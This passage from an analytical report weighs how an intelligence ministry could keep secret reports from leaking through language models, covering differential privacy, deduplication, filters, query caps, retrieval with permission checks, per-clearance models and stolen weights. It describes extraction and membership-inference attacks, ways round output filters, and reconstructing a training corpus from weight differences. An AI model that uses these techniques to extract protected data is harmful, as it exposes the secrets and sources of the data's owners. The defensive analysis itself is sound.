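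Whether a record was in the training data is harder to hide than the record's text. Marek and colleagues tested this kind of membership attack on a 1-billion-weight model after private fine-tuning, using a stand-in trained in the same way on other records from the same dataset. The attack's average AUC fell from 0.98 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 8 on datasets unlike the model's original training data, and from 1.00 to 0.78 on datasets that resembled it. A weaker attack, which compared the model only with the public version it started from, did little better than guessing at ε = 8. Rivals would need records similar to the ministry's to train a good stand-in, so the ministry would gain something by keeping such records from them.

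At ε = 0.1, the stronger attack still averaged an AUC of 0.61 on the first group of datasets and 0.64 on the second. A correct guarantee at that level caps the expected AUC at e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.52. The excess must come from something else, such as chance, differences between the members and non-members, or a fault in the private training. Until the cause is known, these two figures are weak evidence of a leak.

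### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma has 1 billion weights, and in 2025 its developers called it the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. When they prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from its training data, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorized a detectable amount of its training data.

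The developers judged VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with a 2019 version of GPT-2.

| Test (percentage correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
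| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training may not explain the whole performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. VaultGemma trailed furthest on general knowledge, which depends on facts that may appear in only a few documents. An intelligence agency is likely to want that kind of fact from its model.

In 2026, VaultGemma was still the privately pre-trained model that researchers studied. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had it write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's and 39.1% of GPT-2's, although GPT-2's training ended before the Wikipedia articles existed.

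Private fine-tuning had a similar drawback. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that didn't exist when the model was first trained. Wikipedia supported 32.9% of the model's claims about AI topics without fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it supported 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. If a ministry fine-tuned a model on ten thousand reports at ε = 8, the model might therefore learn very little from them.

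The private models produced false statements about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out, because the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next words. This makes an attacker's work harder, since she has to sort through more false statements, but the ministry's own officers would get the same errors.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during training. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and a private model might learn more from a larger dataset. Still, the result suggests that the noise can keep a model from learning facts that the formal guarantee barely protects, including ones the owner wants it to learn.

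Private training is also slower and produces a less accurate model. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applied it to the stage that teaches an assistant which of two answers people prefer. With a 3-billion-weight model and ε = 16, training took six times as long as usual. The trained model picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

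Private training reduces accuracy most on rare examples, which it treats much as it treats errors. If the ministry has only one picture of a new submarine, a privately trained model will probably fail to recognise the submarine in another picture. The ministry could lose less accuracy by using private training for the reports and ordinary training for pictures that a rival could easily take itself.

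### Removing duplicates

An owner who can't use private training can at least remove repeated text. Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets, repeated different numbers of times. The attacker extracted none of them when each appeared once, 36% at five copies, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty. A ministry that cut ten copies of a telephone number to one could therefore prevent most of this kind of extraction without adding noise or losing any information.

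Software easily finds exact copies, but it has more trouble matching reports by ten analysts who describe the same agent in different words. Deleting nine of their reports would lose whatever each one added. The ministry could instead replace the agent's name and telephone number with a code throughout the collection. The model would then repeat the code, though, and other details in the reports might still identify him.

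Removing duplicates does not guarantee protection for text that appears only once, as Al Sahili and colleagues found with the Enron emails. Training passes over a small collection several times, so the model sees even a unique report more than once. The owner can lower the number of passes, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Limits on answers and queries

Output filters can catch text the model has memorized if it has a fixed form or appears on a list of secrets. A user may get around the list by asking for a summary or translation, which can reveal the secret without using the listed words.

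A strict filter can confirm a secret. Suppose it blocks any answer containing the true sailing day of a frigate, and an insider has the model repeat seven sentences that each name a different day of the week. The filter blocks only the sentence with "Thursday", so she learns that the frigate sails on Thursday. To avoid this, the ministry would have to block every sentence about sailing days, including those that officers need. It would also have to keep the filter's list as secure as the reports, since the list contains the most sensitive facts in them.

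Less detailed answers, such as a ship class without a score, reveal less per query, but Shokri and colleagues found that they only weaken membership inference. The equivalent for a model that writes text is to limit the length of its answers. A 300-character limit would prevent anyone from copying out a whole report at once, but an agent's name would still fit.

Query caps work against attacks that need many queries. If a secret appears in 0.2% of answers, an insider limited to 100 queries has an 18% chance of seeing it. Ten such insiders have an 86% chance between them, so the ministry must consider what its users could do together. A cap gives almost no protection to a secret that the model reveals in half its answers.

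Monitoring can miss attackers who ask ordinary questions, as the defences against copying often did. An officer who normally asks about frigates can ask one revealing question about frigates without standing out. Logs are more useful after a secret gets out, when the ministry can search them for answers that contained it and find out who received them. This works only if the ministry kept the full text and the leak went through its own system.

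### Retrieval with permission checks

The ministry can keep its reports out of training and let the model look them up instead. German describes how companies build such systems for US agencies. A commercial model runs on secure servers, while the reports sit in a separate library that the software indexes by meaning. When an analyst asks how many warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches only the library she has clearance to read, then passes the results and her question to the model. Many of these systems delete the exchange when the session ends.

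An Iraq analyst who asks this system about agents in China gets nothing, however often she repeats the question, because her library has no reports on China and the model wasn't trained on any. No attack on the weights can recover a report that wasn't used in training. The ministry can also delete a report from the library in a moment, but it can't do the same with a report the model was trained on.

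The protection works only if the permissions are right. A clerk who files a report in the wrong library exposes it to everyone who can search there, and the model will find it faster than a person would. The ministry must also check permissions before the search. If the software searches everything and then relies on the model to withhold what the user isn't allowed to see, a clever question may get the model to reveal it.

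Permission checks can't help when users need answers based on reports they may not read. An allied captain, for example, might need to know whether a port is safe without learning who reported a mine there. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with differential privacy. Retrieval software scores each document by how well it matches the question, and *ScoreShield* (2026) releases those scores with differential privacy. In one of its tests, Gemma3-12B answered 55% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, 39% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 10. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% at ε = 100, but the privacy guarantee at that level is too weak to have practical meaning.

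Answering more questions weakens the guarantee further. Ten answers with ε = 1 each may together give the training data no more protection than one answer with ε = 10. Private training avoids this problem because the owner adds the noise once, before anyone sends a query.

Retrieval suits the ministry's reports better than its images. An officer can have the model look up what a report contains, but the image recogniser must be trained on many pictures to tell a frigate from a destroyer.

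### A separate model for each clearance

If the ministry wants to train on secret reports, it can train one model for each group of people who may see the same material. This would address Aalok Mehta's concern about a single model that serves a whole department. A model trained only on Iraq reports can't reveal anything from the China reports, whatever its users ask.

Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of access, and an analyst cleared for three compartments would want a model trained on all three. Storing that many models may be practical with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. For a model with 1 billion weights, Marek and colleagues trained only about 1 million this way. The ministry could keep one shared model and 1,023 sets of additional weights, and those sets together would take up about as much space as a second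 full model.

A model trained on 300 reports will usually be worse than one trained on ten thousand, and the ministry may be tempted to compensate with more passes through the data, which increases memorization. Separate models also can't find connections between compartments, such as a Chinese missile part that turns up in Iraq, and Emily Harding's catch-22 applies to each of them.

Separation doesn't protect secrets from people inside a compartment. An analyst cleared to read finished reports on China isn't necessarily allowed to know the sources' names. Noor and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, and their ordinary models still leaked most of the secrets that appeared often enough. The ministry could remove the names before training, or use private training within each compartment.

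### If somebody steals the weights

Many of these limits stop working once a thief runs the model on her own computer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting the weights of the most advanced models. It found that a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its design, which she might infer from the weights themselves. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked permanently.

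RAND considered weights easier to guard than a model's design, which an engineer can remember. Leading models take up terabytes, so an owner has a chance of noticing the copying, and most staff can work through software that lets them run the model without reading the file. A small model lacks the protection of size. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy, but the 2-gigabyte ship recogniser takes about 33 minutes and fits on a memory stick. If the ministry puts a copy on each allied ship so that captains can use it offline, a rival could get the weights by capturing one ship.

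| Limit | Effect after a thief has copied the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters, coarser answers, query caps and logs | None, because the thief runs the model herself |
| Removing duplicates | The model has still memorized less |
| Differential privacy | The same bound applies as before |
| Separate models | The thief gets only the compartments that the stolen model learned from |
| Retrieval | The reports stay in the library, unless the thief takes that too |

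A thief who has the weights can see the exact probability of every token, try as many answers as she likes, and fine-tune the model to recover passages it no longer reproduces.

A thief may learn still more if the ministry started from a public model. Since training adds steps to the starting weights, she can download the public model and subtract its weights from the stolen ones. The difference is the sum of all the steps that the secret reports caused. She can't separate that sum into individual reports, but she can calculate the step that any document of her own would have caused and check whether it points in a similar direction to the sum. By checking many public documents this way, she could assemble a collection that resembles the secret one in subject and style. The collection would give her a good idea of what the ministry reads about, but not the words of any report she didn't already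 have.

The number of weights the ministry trained sets an upper limit on how much she can recover. LoRA additions with 1 million weights of two bytes each take up 2 megabytes, while the ten thousand reports take up 120 megabytes. The additions therefore have room for about 170 complete reports, or several times as many if compressed. Full fine-tuning of a billion weights sets no such limit in practice.

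Retrieval has the opposite weakness. The stolen weights would contain none of the reports, but a thief who reached the library would have all ten thousand in their original wording. The thief wouldn't need to extract the reports from the model or wonder whether it had made them up.
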